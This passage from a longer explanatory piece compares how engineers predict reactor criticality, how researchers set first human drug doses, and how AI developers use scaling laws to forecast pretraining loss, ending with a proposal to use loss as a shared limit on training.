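The crew filled the third of the core beside detector B first, then the third beside detector C. A straight line through detector C's last two readings would have predicted criticality at 51 assemblies, and a line through detector A's last two would have predicted it at 80. The core was still subcritical with all 73 assemblies in place and the rods inserted. The formula was correct, but the share of neutrons that each shield detector counted changed as the core filled.

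After the 29th assembly, the crew would suspend loading if 1/M fell below a set line on at least two of the three detectors near the center. The readings never crossed this line, which was meant to ensure that one more assembly could not make the reactor critical even with every rod withdrawn.

Calculations had predicted that the reactor could become critical with 58 assemblies and all rods out. The crew stopped loading at 59 and began to withdraw the rods, first in 3-inch steps and finally in a 0.4-inch step. Nobody was moving fuel now, and the average of the three shield detectors was good enough to use. It predicted criticality with the last six rods at 31.3 inches. With those rods at 31 inches, the operators pulled one a little further and the reactor became critical.

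A badly placed detector can also make criticality seem farther away than it is. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a case at Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled power station in Colorado. Its detectors sat at the sides of the reactor vessel and responded mainly to the outer part of the core. When operators withdrew the inner and outer control rods by different amounts, 1/M fell slowly at first and steeply later. An early extrapolation from such a curve overestimates the distance to criticality. The plant then restricted how operators could move the rods.

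### Predicting criticality before loading any fuel

Engineers also calculate the critical point in advance from the core's materials and geometry. The 1/M plot then gives them an independent check as they approach it.

The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment in Tennessee ran on uranium dissolved in liquid salt. The crew added uranium-235 in four large batches, until the plot showed they were within 0.8 kg of criticality, and then switched to 85-gram capsules. After the seventh capsule, the plot indicated that one more would be enough, and the eighth made the reactor critical on June 1, 1965. The uranium concentration at that point was within 1% of the calculated value.

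The Superphénix reactor in France was nearly as predictable, even though it was the largest of its type ever built. *Superphénix Core-Loading Strategy Using the Checkerboard Pattern* (Flamenbaum, de Wouters and colleagues, 1990) reports a difference of 0.12% in k between calculation and measurement for the first critical loading.

Predictions for Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor were less accurate. Two separate calculations predicted that it would become critical with 16 columns of fuel, give or take one, but it needed 19. Bays and colleagues list several causes, including wrong assumptions about impurities in the graphite and not accounting for neutrons that streamed through empty control rod holes. When engineers corrected the impurities and some other details, the calculation gave 18, give or take one. The original error was three times the stated uncertainty, but it was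 on the safe side because criticality came later than expected. The crew also plotted 1/M after each loading, so they did not depend on the calculation to know how close the reactor was to criticality.

### Delayed neutrons and the real danger line

The danger of passing criticality depends on how fast the neutrons multiply once k is above 1. Engineers measure the excess of k over 1 as *reactivity*, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is almost equal to k − 1 when k is close to 1.

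A typical neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. If k were 1.001 and every neutron behaved this way, there would be 10,000 generations a second, each 0.1% larger than the last. TU Dresden calculates that power would rise by a factor of about 22,000 in one second, which is too fast for anyone to control.

Control is possible because 0.641% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are *delayed*. Certain fragments of the split nuclei release them by radioactive decay, with half-lives from 0.23 to 56 seconds. The other neutrons are *prompt*, meaning they appear at once. The delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to 0.083 seconds, so with k at 1.001, power rises by only about 1% in one second.

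Averaging all the neutrons together hides a small early jump in power. The *point kinetics* equations, which treat the whole core as a single point, keep the two kinds of neutron apart:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/l) n + λC + S

dC/dt = (β/l) n − λC

Here n is the number of neutrons, C is the number of fragments that have yet to release a delayed neutron, and λ is the rate at which those fragments decay. β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, l is the time between generations of prompt neutrons, and S is the neutron source. If reactivity suddenly rises to 0.001, the equations give a jump in power of about 18% within a tenth of a second, as the prompt neutrons respond. Power then grows by about 1.4% a second, doubling roughly every 49 seconds, which gives an operator time to push the rods back in.

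The most important term in the equations is ρ − β. While reactivity is below the delayed fraction, this term is negative, and the chain reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. Once reactivity exceeds the delayed fraction, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone. At a reactivity 0.001 above the delayed fraction, power again rises by a factor of about 22,000 every second, which is too fast for the control rods to counter.

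For a core fueled with uranium-235, the failure boundary is at a k of about 1.0064, while the 1/M plot predicts where k will reach 1. The gap acts as a safety margin. Its size depends on the fuel, but engineers know it from nuclear data before the test.

A small rod movement can take a reactor from criticality to the danger line. Suppose k was 0.95 at the start of the DOE example. Each inch of withdrawal then adds about 0.004 to k, and the danger line is less than 2 inches beyond the critical position. An operator who trusted the first prediction of 22 inches and pulled the rods straight to 16 would have taken the reactor past both criticality and the danger line.

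Reactor designers add limits that do not depend on any prediction. According to TU Dresden, the internationally recommended maximum rate for adding reactivity is 0.01% per second. At that rate, a reactor takes about a minute to go from criticality to prompt criticality, where reactivity equals the delayed neutron fraction. The Dresden training reactor also holds so little excess fuel that its reactivity can reach only about 0.3%, less than half that fraction.

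### Temperature feedback

Once a reactor produces enough power to heat itself, its temperature affects k. In most designs, heating reduces reactivity because hot fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, and materials let more neutrons escape as they expand. The *temperature coefficient* is the change in reactivity for each degree of heating. In the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment it was about −0.0073% per °F, so warming the core by 14°F canceled a reactivity of 0.001.

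Two tests that Bays and colleagues describe show how strong this effect can be. At Superphénix, operators withdrew the control rods enough to add 0.003% reactivity and left them there. Power rose slowly, then leveled off at about 20 megawatts, under 1% of the reactor's full output, because the heat had canceled the added reactivity. At the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, operators increased the cooling over six hours without touching the rods. Power rose smoothly with the cooling, from 4 kilowatts to 354.

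During the approach to criticality, the reactor produces too little heat for feedback to lower reactivity significantly. Some reactors can also enter states in which feedback raises reactivity instead, as at Chernobyl in 1986, where more steam in the core increased power.

### Tests after first criticality

Before running a reactor at full power, engineers need to know that the core will behave as the safety analysis assumes. Bays and colleagues describe startup testing as a series of hold points, each at a higher power, temperature and pressure than the last. At each hold point, engineers test the equipment that must handle hazards at the next one, while power is still low enough that nobody's safety depends on that equipment working.

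Much of the testing compares predictions with measurements. The most direct comparison is of the boron concentration or rod position at which the reactor becomes critical, because an error anywhere in the calculation of k affects the prediction. Engineers also measure *rod worth*, the reactivity that a control rod removes when fully inserted. At the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, engineers pulled a rod out a short way, timed how fast the power grew, and used the kinetics equations to convert that rate into reactivity. To find the temperature coefficient, they heated the whole core at about 15°F an hour and noted how far they had to move a rod to keep the reactor critical.

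The results from three reactors in the Idaho review vary a good deal.

| Reactor and quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Molten Salt Reactor Experiment: uranium at criticality (grams per liter) | 33.06 | 32.85 |
| Molten Salt Reactor Experiment: worth of all control rods | 5.46% | 5.59% |
| Molten Salt Reactor Experiment: temperature coefficient (per °F) | −0.0081% | −0.0073% |
| Fort St. Vrain: shutdown margin | 9.8% | 9.6% |
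| High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor: fuel columns at criticality | 16 ± 1 | 19 |
| High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor: control rod worth | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor: temperature coefficient where the error was largest (per °C) | −0.0025% | −0.01% |

The *shutdown margin* is how far below criticality the control rods can hold the core. Engineers predicted it well at Fort St. Vrain, but temperature coefficients were harder to predict. At its worst point, the Japanese calculation gave only a quarter of the measured value. This error was on the safe side, because the real core resisted a rise in power more strongly than expected. At the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, the calculation overestimated the feedback by 11%, which is the less safe direction.

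### Acceptance bands

Before the test, engineers write down how far the result may differ from the prediction, based on how much error the safety analysis can tolerate. Many plants set two limits. If the difference exceeds the smaller limit, called the review criterion, engineers must look for an explanation. If it also exceeds the larger limit, called the acceptance criterion, an assumption in the safety analysis may be false. For the critical boron concentration, common limits are 50 parts per million for review and 100 for acceptance. The ISO (2022) standard on startup tests covers review criteria but not acceptance criteria.

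Some acceptance bands have only one limit. At the Fast Flux Test Facility, Bennett and colleagues required each control rod to have at least half its predicted worth but set no upper limit, since a rod that absorbs more neutrons than expected makes the reactor easier to shut down. The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment's published reports contain no acceptance criteria, so its good agreement with prediction was not a formal pass.

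NRC's *Changes related to Section 3.1.2, Core Reactivity* (2015) requires the measured core reactivity of the AP1000, a modern American pressurized water reactor, to be within 1% of the prediction. Operators check this after each refueling, before they go to power, and about once a month later in the cycle. During the equivalent of the first 60 days at full power, engineers may adjust the predicted values to match the measured ones. After that adjustment, the monthly check mainly detects new changes rather than the original prediction error.

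If the difference exceeds 1%, the operators have seven days to re-examine the core design and the safety analysis, show that the core is acceptable and set any restrictions it needs. If they cannot, they must shut the reactor down within six hours. A large difference could mean that the fuel or the control rods differ from what the analysis assumes, and that the rods might not shut the reactor down with enough margin.

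The 1% band is wider than the gap of about 0.64% between criticality and the danger line. A calculation could therefore pass this test and still be too inaccurate for operators to use in deciding when to stop withdrawing the rods. They need the count rate during the approach to make that decision.

### When a result falls outside the band

At reactors that the US Department of Energy regulates, a missed acceptance criterion stops the test program. Bays and colleagues explain that engineers then look for the error, which may be in the design calculation, the arrangement of the core, the fuel or the instruments. If they cannot resolve it, or if the reactor does not match its safety analysis, they must notify the department and take corrective action.

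When a prediction is wrong, engineers may correct the calculation. Superphénix's control rods reduced reactivity by about 10% less than predicted, an error on the unsafe side. The operators set up a task force, which adjusted the calculations to fit the measurements. This made later predictions for that reactor more accurate, but agreement with the same measurements was no longer independent evidence that the method worked.

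In other cases engineers change the hardware or the limit. Before the High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor was fueled, a heating test showed that the shielding above the core was getting hotter than its design allowed, so the team modified the cooling. Later, at 20 megawatts, the plate that supports the core was hotter than predicted, and extrapolation showed that it would exceed its 470°C limit at the full power of 30 megawatts. The team found the cause, repeated the analysis and raised the limit to 530°C. Raising a limit after a bad result is safe only if the new analysis is sound, but the hold point gave the team time to do that analysis before the plate reached 470°C.

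## First human doses: predicting exposure and effect

During a reactor startup, operators can check the predicted critical point against the neutron count at every step. Researchers choosing the first human dose of a new drug have no measurements of it in people, so they have to rely on experiments on animals and cells.

A team planning the first human doses needs to predict both the drug's exposure and its effect. Exposure, the subject of *pharmacokinetics*, is how much of the drug reaches the blood and how long it stays there. Effect, the subject of *pharmacodynamics*, is what the drug then does to the body. A team can get the exposure right and still badly misjudge the effect.

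### From dose to exposure

The simplest pharmacokinetic model treats the body as a single well-mixed container. Its volume, V, is the amount of fluid the drug would have to fill to give the concentration that researchers measure in the blood. The *clearance*, CL, is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each hour. After an injection of dose D, the concentration at time t is

C = (D/V) × e^(−(CL/V) × t)

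The half-life is 0.693 × V/CL. The total exposure, which is the area under a graph of concentration against time, is D/CL.

Suppose a person receives 100 mg of a drug with a volume of 50 liters and a clearance of 5 liters an hour. The concentration starts at 2 mg per liter and halves every 6.9 hours, and the total exposure is 20 mg·hours per liter. If the true clearance is 2.5 liters an hour, the starting concentration is the same, but the half-life and total exposure double. Most studies of accuracy therefore concentrate on clearance. For a drug taken by mouth, researchers must also predict the *bioavailability*, the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream.

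The model assumes that clearance is the same at every dose, but the enzymes that break down a drug have a limited capacity. Under the standard equation for such enzymes, increasing a steady infusion 1.8 times, from 50% to 90% of their maximum rate, raises the drug's concentration in the blood ninefold. EMA therefore advises smaller dose increases when there are signs that exposure may rise faster than the dose.

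### Starting from the highest harmless dose in animals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the most common way to choose a first dose for healthy volunteers in *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005). Researchers give groups of animals different doses to find the *no observed adverse effect level* (NOAEL), the highest dose that causes no significant increase in adverse effects compared with an untreated group.

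They then convert it to a human dose. Small animals usually clear a drug faster for their weight than large ones, so the same dose per kilogram would give a person a higher exposure. The standard conversion assumes that doses are equivalent if they are equal per square meter of body surface. Surface area grows roughly with body weight to the power 0.67, which gives

human dose (mg/kg) = animal dose (mg/kg) × (animal weight/human weight)^0.33

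The FDA publishes a standard conversion factor for each species so that companies do not have to weigh every animal. Researchers then divide the converted dose by a safety factor, normally at least 10. The table shows the resulting doses if the highest harmless dose in animals was 50 mg/kg.

| Species | Conversion factor | Equivalent human dose (mg/kg) | Highest starting dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
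| Mouse | 0.081 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| Rat | 0.162 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Monkey | 0.324 | 16.2 | 1.62 |
| Dog | 0.541 | 27.1 | 2.71 |

Based on the rat result, the first dose for a 60 kg person can be up to 49 mg. When researchers have results from several species, they use the one that gives the lowest human dose, unless they have evidence that another species predicts effects in people better.

The conversion from animal to human doses has a safety margin built into it. Later analyses of a set of cancer drugs found that the highest tolerable doses in different species matched best when scaled by body weight to the power of 0.75 instead of 0.67. Using 0.75 would nearly double the human dose calculated from mice and raise the one calculated from monkeys by about a quarter. FDA kept 0.67, partly because it gives lower starting doses and partly because nobody had shown which power is best for harmless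 doses.

The safety factor of 10 is a convention, which FDA describes as "a historically accepted value", whereas the flutterometer's margin is calculated from a model's measured error. Companies should raise the factor if harm increases steeply with dose, is irreversible, or appears in animals without early signs, or if the drug acts on a part of the body's chemistry that no earlier drug has targeted. How far to raise it is a matter of judgment. Among conventional drugs that Japan approved from 2008 to 2012, the factor was above 10 in many fields of medicine other than cancer.

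Cancer trials often accept more risk because the first people to receive the drug are patients with no other treatment left. In *Considerations on the Calculation of the Human Equivalent Dose from Toxicology Studies*, Elmeliegy, Udata and colleagues (2021) start from the highest dose that was not severely toxic to the animals and divide by 6 instead of 10.

### Scaling clearance by body weight

*Allometric scaling* applies the same idea to clearance:

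human clearance = animal clearance × (human weight/animal weight)^b

To give the same total exposure, a dose must rise in proportion to clearance, so converting doses by surface area assumes that b is 0.67. For antibodies, which are large proteins that bind to one specific target, Elmeliegy and colleagues cite studies that put b between 0.79 and 0.96. They suggest that this is because the body removes antibodies mainly by breaking down protein, rather than through the liver enzymes and kidneys that clear most small molecules.

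The equivalent human dose depends heavily on b. If an antibody's safe dose in monkeys is 50 mg/kg, the usual assumptions give an equivalent human dose of 16 mg/kg. Setting b to 0.9 and using more realistic body weights raises it to 38 mg/kg. For very large proteins injected into the bloodstream, the FDA treats the same dose per kilogram as equivalent in animals and people.

*Rat as a Predictive Model for Human Clearance and Bioavailability* reports average antibody clearance of 0.389 milliliters per hour per kilogram in monkeys and 0.222 in people. Using the monkey figure unscaled would overestimate human clearance by 75%. Scaling it from a 3 kg monkey to a 60 kg person with an exponent b of 0.85 gives 0.248, which is only 12% too high.

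Averages don't show the errors for single drugs, though. The rank correlation with human clearance was 0.67 for monkeys and 0.57 for rats, where 1 would mean that the antibodies ranked in the same order in that species and in humans. Antibodies that monkeys clear quickly tend to leave the human body quickly too, but there are many exceptions.

### Modeling the organs

A *physiologically based* model replaces the single container with a set of organs joined by the bloodstream. For a tissue that does not break down the drug, the equation is

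V dC/dt = Q × (C_blood − C/K)

Here V is the volume of the tissue, C is the drug's concentration in it, Q is its blood flow and K describes how strongly the drug collects there. Researchers know the size and blood flow of human organs. They estimate K from the drug's chemistry and measure how fast human liver cells break the drug down. These inputs make the model mechanistic, and it can predict human exposure without scaling up results from whole animals.

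A common formula for the liver shows where such a model is fragile:

CL = Q × I/(Q + I)

Q is now the blood flow through the liver, about 90 liters an hour, and I is the clearance that the liver cells could achieve with unlimited blood flow. Suppose laboratory tests give twice the true value of I. If the true value is 900 liters an hour, the predicted clearance rises only from 82 to 86 liters an hour, because blood flow limits it. If the true value is 1 liter an hour, the predicted clearance nearly doubles. Clearance is therefore hardest to predict for drugs that the body removes slowly, which also build up most with repeated doses.

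The experimental cancer drug M8891 had a half-life of about 30 hours in people, four times the prediction, according to *Preclinical Pharmacokinetics and Translational Pharmacokinetic/Pharmacodynamic Modeling of M8891*. The liver probably removes only 0.5–2% of the drug in the blood passing through it. A physiologically based model on its own would have predicted about 14 hours, but the team could not have known beforehand that this forecast would be closer.

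Patients took M8891 every day. The level after each dose would settle at 1.1 times the level after the first if the half-life were 7.5 hours, and at 2.3 times if it were 30 hours. The researchers used the predicted values to plan the dose steps, though they set the starting dose from animal toxicity.

### How accurate exposure predictions are

Pharmacologists commonly count a prediction of clearance as good if it is within a factor of two of the value they later observe. One of the best results is for antibody–drug conjugates, which are antibodies with a toxic drug attached. In *Interspecies Scaling of Antibody–Drug Conjugates (ADC) for the Prediction of Human Clearance*, scaling from three species with a standard correction predicted clearance to within twofold for all seven products. With only seven products, a method that misses by more than twofold for one product in three would still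 get all of them right about 6% of the time. Scaling from two species worked poorly enough that the paper advises against it.

*A Single Animal Species-Based Prediction of Human Clearance and First-in-Human Dose* (Mahmood, 2021) compared predictions for ordinary antibodies based on data from mice, rats and monkeys. The methods included four values of the exponent b, from 0.75 to 0.90, and a simplified physiological model. Data from rats or mice gave reasonably accurate predictions, although many researchers had considered monkeys the best species for this.

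Small molecules vary more, because different enzymes and organs remove them. *DigiLoCS* predicted clearance from measurements on organs-on-chips, small devices containing living cells. The usual model, which treats the chip as a single container, predicted on average 56% of the clearance seen in patients, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. A more detailed model of the chip averaged 104%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. If the errors roughly followed a bell curve, a little over half of the usual model's predictions would be within twofold of the patient values, compared with about 95% of the detailed model's. Both models were tested on drugs whose human clearance was already known, which is an easier test than a new drug.

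Researchers also disagree about which data to use. *Animal to human translation*, a review of published comparisons, lists a 1999 study that predicted clearance best by combining animal and cell data. A 2002 study found that cell data alone did at least as well as data from several species. In another study in the review, predicted half-lives ranged from 42% too short to 100% too long, all within a factor of two. Predictions of the volume V were worse, ranging from 66% too low to 139% too high.

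A twofold error in predicted exposure is tolerable when the starting dose includes a tenfold safety factor. Researchers can also correct the error early by measuring drug levels in the first volunteers' blood, as the tuberculosis team did.

Regulators have differed over how far to rely on exposure when setting the first dose. In 2005, FDA told companies to use the doses and toxic effects seen in animals, because most companies lacked the data for a sound pharmacokinetic model. It also warned that the toxic substance may be an unidentified breakdown product, in which case a model of the original drug would track the wrong chemical. In its 2017 guideline, EMA said that comparing the expected exposure in people with the exposure that had an effect in animals is more relevant than comparing doses.

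### When animals lack the human response

Exposure depends on blood flow, body size and enzymes, which differ between species mostly in degree. But a toxic effect may depend on a response that the test animal lacks. A rat, for example, cannot report a severe headache, which the FDA lists among the harms that animal studies may miss.

Others come from differences in biology. Certain antisense drugs, which block the production of a chosen protein, can set off a part of the immune system called complement in humans and monkeys but not in rodents. A company that tested only rodents could find a high dose harmless and miss this danger. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* describes a more extreme case, a brain tumor drug that binds only to the human form of its target on immune cells. The researchers could test it only on cells and in mice altered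 to carry human material.

The antibody TGN1412, which activates immune cells, shows how such a difference can make a calculated dose unsafe. Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg, equivalent to about 16 mg/kg in people, and the developers divided the human equivalent by 160 to get a starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg. In 2006, every volunteer who received that dose had a life-threatening immune reaction.

A safety factor allows for people being somewhat more sensitive than animals. If the animals do not have the dangerous response at all, their highest harmless dose cannot be used to predict what dose will trigger it in people. Dividing that dose by 10, or by 160, therefore does not ensure that the result is safe.

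### Starting from the lowest dose with any effect

The alternative is to estimate the lowest dose that would have any biological effect in people, and start there or below. Pharmacologists call this dose the *minimal anticipated biological effect level*, or MABEL. They estimate it mainly from tests on human cells, so the estimate does not depend on animals reacting as people would.

One way is to calculate *receptor occupancy*, the share of the drug's targets that have drug attached to them:

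occupancy = C/(C + Kd)

C is the concentration of the drug, and Kd is the concentration at which half of the targets are occupied. A low Kd means that the drug binds tightly. For an antibody with a Kd of 2 nanomoles per liter, the formula gives these results:

| Concentration (nanomoles per liter) | Occupancy |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 90% |

To find a dose, researchers convert the concentration into milligrams. Suppose they want 10% occupancy, which requires 0.22 nanomoles per liter. For an antibody of typical size (150,000 daltons), that is 0.033 mg per liter. If the antibody spreads at first through about 3 liters of blood plasma, the dose is 0.1 mg, or 0.0017 mg/kg for a 60 kg person.

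TGN1412's starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg was about 60 times higher than that. At 0.1 mg/kg, the antibody in this example would occupy 87% of its targets, which is clearly more than a minimal effect.

The formula assumes that the drug has reached equilibrium with its targets and far outnumbers them. It gives only the amount of binding, and how much binding is safe depends on what the target does. Elmeliegy and colleagues report that first doses with 20–80% occupancy could be acceptable for antibodies that block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that restrain the immune system. For antibodies that use a protein called CD3 to pull immune cells onto tumor cells, doses with as little as 10% occupancy exceeded the highest dose that patients could tolerate or had received.

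For CD3-type drugs, researchers test how human cells respond to the drug. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* calculates a dose from both human cells and animal data. The team found the concentration that produced 10% of the maximum killing of tumor cells in the laboratory, then calculated that a four-hour infusion of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram would produce the same peak concentration in a patient's blood. The animal data, with a safety factor of 10, gave 3.2 nanograms per kilogram. The team chose 3 nanograms per kilogram, or 180 nanograms for a 60 kg person.

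The two answers agreed closely, but the first depended on choosing 10% as the minimal effect. *Translational PK/PD and the first-in-human dose selection of a PD1/IL15* describes another immune drug and treats the concentration that produces 50% of the maximum effect as a conservative starting point. If the effect follows the same curve as receptor occupancy, that concentration is nine times the one that produces 10%, so this choice alone can change the starting dose ninefold.

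Researchers have gradually begun to base starting doses on the dose expected to have a minimal effect. They used this method in 6% of the first-in-human antibody trials published from 1990 to 2007, and in 32% of those published from 2011 to 2013. Across the whole period, the median safety factor was 10 in trials that used this method, while the medians for other methods ranged from 32 to 53. The difference was not statistically significant, but it makes sense, since a dose expected to do very little needs less extra margin. Only 49 of the 79 trials reported how the researchers had chosen the starting dose.

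### The case against very low starting doses

A first dose can be too low to help anyone, and for people with advanced cancer, the trial drug may be the last treatment they try. Suppose researchers start at one-thousandth of the dose that works and double it at each step. They need ten steps to reach the working dose, so if they treat three patients at each dose, the first 30 patients receive too little.

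Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) wrote *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL* for the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), whose working group includes scientists from regulators, companies and universities. They credit MABEL with making trials safer after TGN1412, but argue that very cautious starting doses have prolonged trials and left patients with too little drug to benefit. They propose a decision tree that matches the dose-selection method to the risk, and models that researchers update with results from earlier human trials.

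An earlier HESI paper, *Beyond MABEL* (2024), explains why one rule may not suit every immune drug. Drugs that stimulate the immune system tend to cause harm quickly, while those that suppress it tend to cause harm over long use. A tiny first dose protects well against a reaction within hours, but much less against damage that takes months to appear.

MABEL does not always give the lowest starting dose. Elmeliegy and colleagues describe a cancer antibody for which the highest dose that was not severely toxic to monkeys was 3 micrograms per kilogram a week. Different assumptions led to very different starting doses for this antibody.

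| Basis for the starting dose | Dose (micrograms per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| Amount injected into each monkey, divided by 6 | Under 0.04 each week |
| Surface area, divided by 6 | 0.16 each week |
| Scaling with b = 0.81, divided by 6 | 0.3 each week |
| MABEL | 0.6 every two weeks |

The team chose the MABEL dose, which was the highest of the four, though averaged over time it matched the third. They had reason to trust it because the antibody bound equally well to the monkey and human targets, the targets appeared in similar tissues, and the toxic effects in monkeys were those expected from the antibody's mechanism. Elmeliegy and most of the coauthors worked for Pfizer, so they had an interest in faster trials, but anyone can check the calculation.

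The evidence that MABEL slows trials is mixed. In the antibody trials from 1990 to 2013, the average number of dose steps did not differ significantly between methods. But only 11 of those trials used MABEL, and the number of steps does not show how many patients received too low a dose. The trials also don't settle which method is safer, because most did not report whether the first dose was safe. The only trial that reported an unsafe first dose had started from the highest dose that was harmless in animals.

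Deaths in phase 1 trials are very rare. Over about 50 years, 12 were reported worldwide, five of them possibly caused by the drug, or about one for every 500,000 participants. This record reflects low starting doses, small dose increases and close monitoring as well as good predictions, so it cannot show how accurate the predictions were.

If the starting dose has to be low, researchers can save time by raising it in larger steps until they see signs of an effect. In the traditional "3 + 3" design, they treat three patients at a dose and move up if none has a serious reaction. If one does, they treat three more, and if two or more do, they stop. In newer designs, they fit a curve of risk against dose, update it after each group and use it to choose the next dose. Elmeliegy and colleagues recommend more efficient designs when uncertainty forces researchers to start with a low dose.

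### Replacing animal tests with models

Regulators are now encouraging companies to rely less on animal tests. In April 2025, FDA announced a plan to replace them, where possible, with computer models and tests on human cells. The plan began with antibodies, for which differences between species are a particular problem. In May 2026, the agency proposed fewer animal studies for certain cancer drugs, in some cases with one species instead of two (*Streamlined approach could reduce time and cost to bring new cancer drugs*, 2026).

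FDA (2026) then issued a rule on September 21 removing wording that could suggest only animal tests are acceptable. The rule does not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. In its 2017 guideline, EMA already asks companies to avoid using live animals wherever a scientifically satisfactory alternative exists. EMA still generally expects companies to determine the highest harmless dose. They can base the first dose on that, on the MABEL or on the dose that has the intended effect, depending on how uncertain the evidence is.

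The most relevant document on choosing the first dose is FDA's *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level* (2026), a draft published for comment in June. A quantitative systems pharmacology model uses linked equations for each stage of a drug's action, such as binding to a cell, activating it and releasing signals to other cells. Researchers can use the model to calculate a dose's effect in people even if no animal responds to the drug. FDA describes the draft as part of a continuing move away from using animal toxicity to choose first doses. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a review of drugs that join an antibody to an immune signal, describes a growing role for these models because MABEL-based doses can be too conservative and suitable animals are often lacking.

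Drug companies welcomed the draft but saw practical problems (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach*). Moderna wanted clearer advice on how large a response counts as a minimal effect. AbbVie pointed out that results from one person or a very small group may vary too much to show whether a model is right.

The industry group PhRMA objected to the advice to check a model's predictions against independent data. It wrote that this may be "difficult, or impossible" for the first drug that works in a new way, because nobody has yet given such a drug to a person. PhRMA asked FDA to accept other support in these cases, such as laboratory experiments, data from related drugs and checks against the first human results. The human results can improve the model for later doses, but they arrive too late to test it before the first volunteer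 takes the drug.

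## Pretraining loss as a measure of how far AI training has gone

Before a large training run, AI developers train a series of much smaller models by the same method, measure the pretraining loss of each, and use the pattern to predict the loss of the larger model. This works well. Drug developers have no comparable small version of a human to test on. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies use loss to agree on how far training may go for now. The value of such a limit depends on how closely a model's loss is tied to what the model can do.

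### How a scaling law works

The simplest scaling law relates the loss, L, to the training compute, C:

L(C) = E + A/C^a

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict the name that follows "My sister's name is". The term A/C^a is the part of the loss that more training can remove. The exponent a determines how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows, and A determines its size. Researchers find all three constants by fitting the formula to models they have already trained, so a scaling law describes a trend without explaining the mechanism behind it.

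Suppose a developer trains three small models and measures these losses:

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Fall from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | – |
| 10²¹ | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| 10²² | 2.19 | 0.21 |

The second fall is 0.7 times the first. If the pattern continues, the next falls will be 0.147, 0.103 and so on, and all the remaining falls will total 0.49. E is therefore 2.19 − 0.49 = 1.70. The other constants are a = 0.155 and A = about 1,250. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times the largest of the three, the formula predicts a loss of 1.70 + 0.49 × 0.7³ = 1.87.

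The developer can also use the formula to calculate how much computation a loss limit allows. If the company had promised not to let the loss fall below 1.90, it could use up to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

As with damping curves, small errors grow when the developer extrapolates. If the third loss had been 2.20 instead of 2.19, the same steps would give E = 1.80 and a prediction of 1.92 for the large run, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement would become an error of 0.05 in the prediction. Developers reduce this problem by fitting the curve to many small runs, but E is still hard to estimate precisely. For one large collection of text, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E at 1.69 in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve to the same results two years later and got 1.82.

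The formula also holds only when the kind of data, network design and training method stay the same at every size. Suppose researchers find a method that reaches any given loss with a tenth of the compute. The company in the example would then reach its limit of 1.90 at 3 × 10²³ operations, but the old formula would still predict 3 × 10²⁴.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The best-known success of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measuring their loss on internal code kept out of the training data. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI predicted the final loss. GPT-4's actual loss was very close to the prediction, though the report shows the match only on a graph and gives no figure for the error. By comparison, the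 flutter methods that use flight data alone did not become reliable until about three-quarters of the flutter speed.

OpenAI also tried to predict an ability. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and measured the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that produce working code. This time the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For a group of problems, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate and fitted a curve much like a scaling law:

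−average(log pass rate) = α/C^k

Here α and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to the small models. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

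This method works only on problems that the small models sometimes solve. If one model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 100, forecasters can extrapolate the trend. If neither ever solves it, the pass rate is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so they have no trend to extrapolate. The method therefore cannot predict when a model will gain an ability that all the smaller ones lack.

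OpenAI's staff have described the same gap between loss and ability. One speaker in a discussion recorded in the notes *GPT 4.5* said that researchers can predict the loss, and that a lower loss means "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

### The proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. He argued that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. The two are equivalent because a good predictor can store likely text in few bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit to store, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

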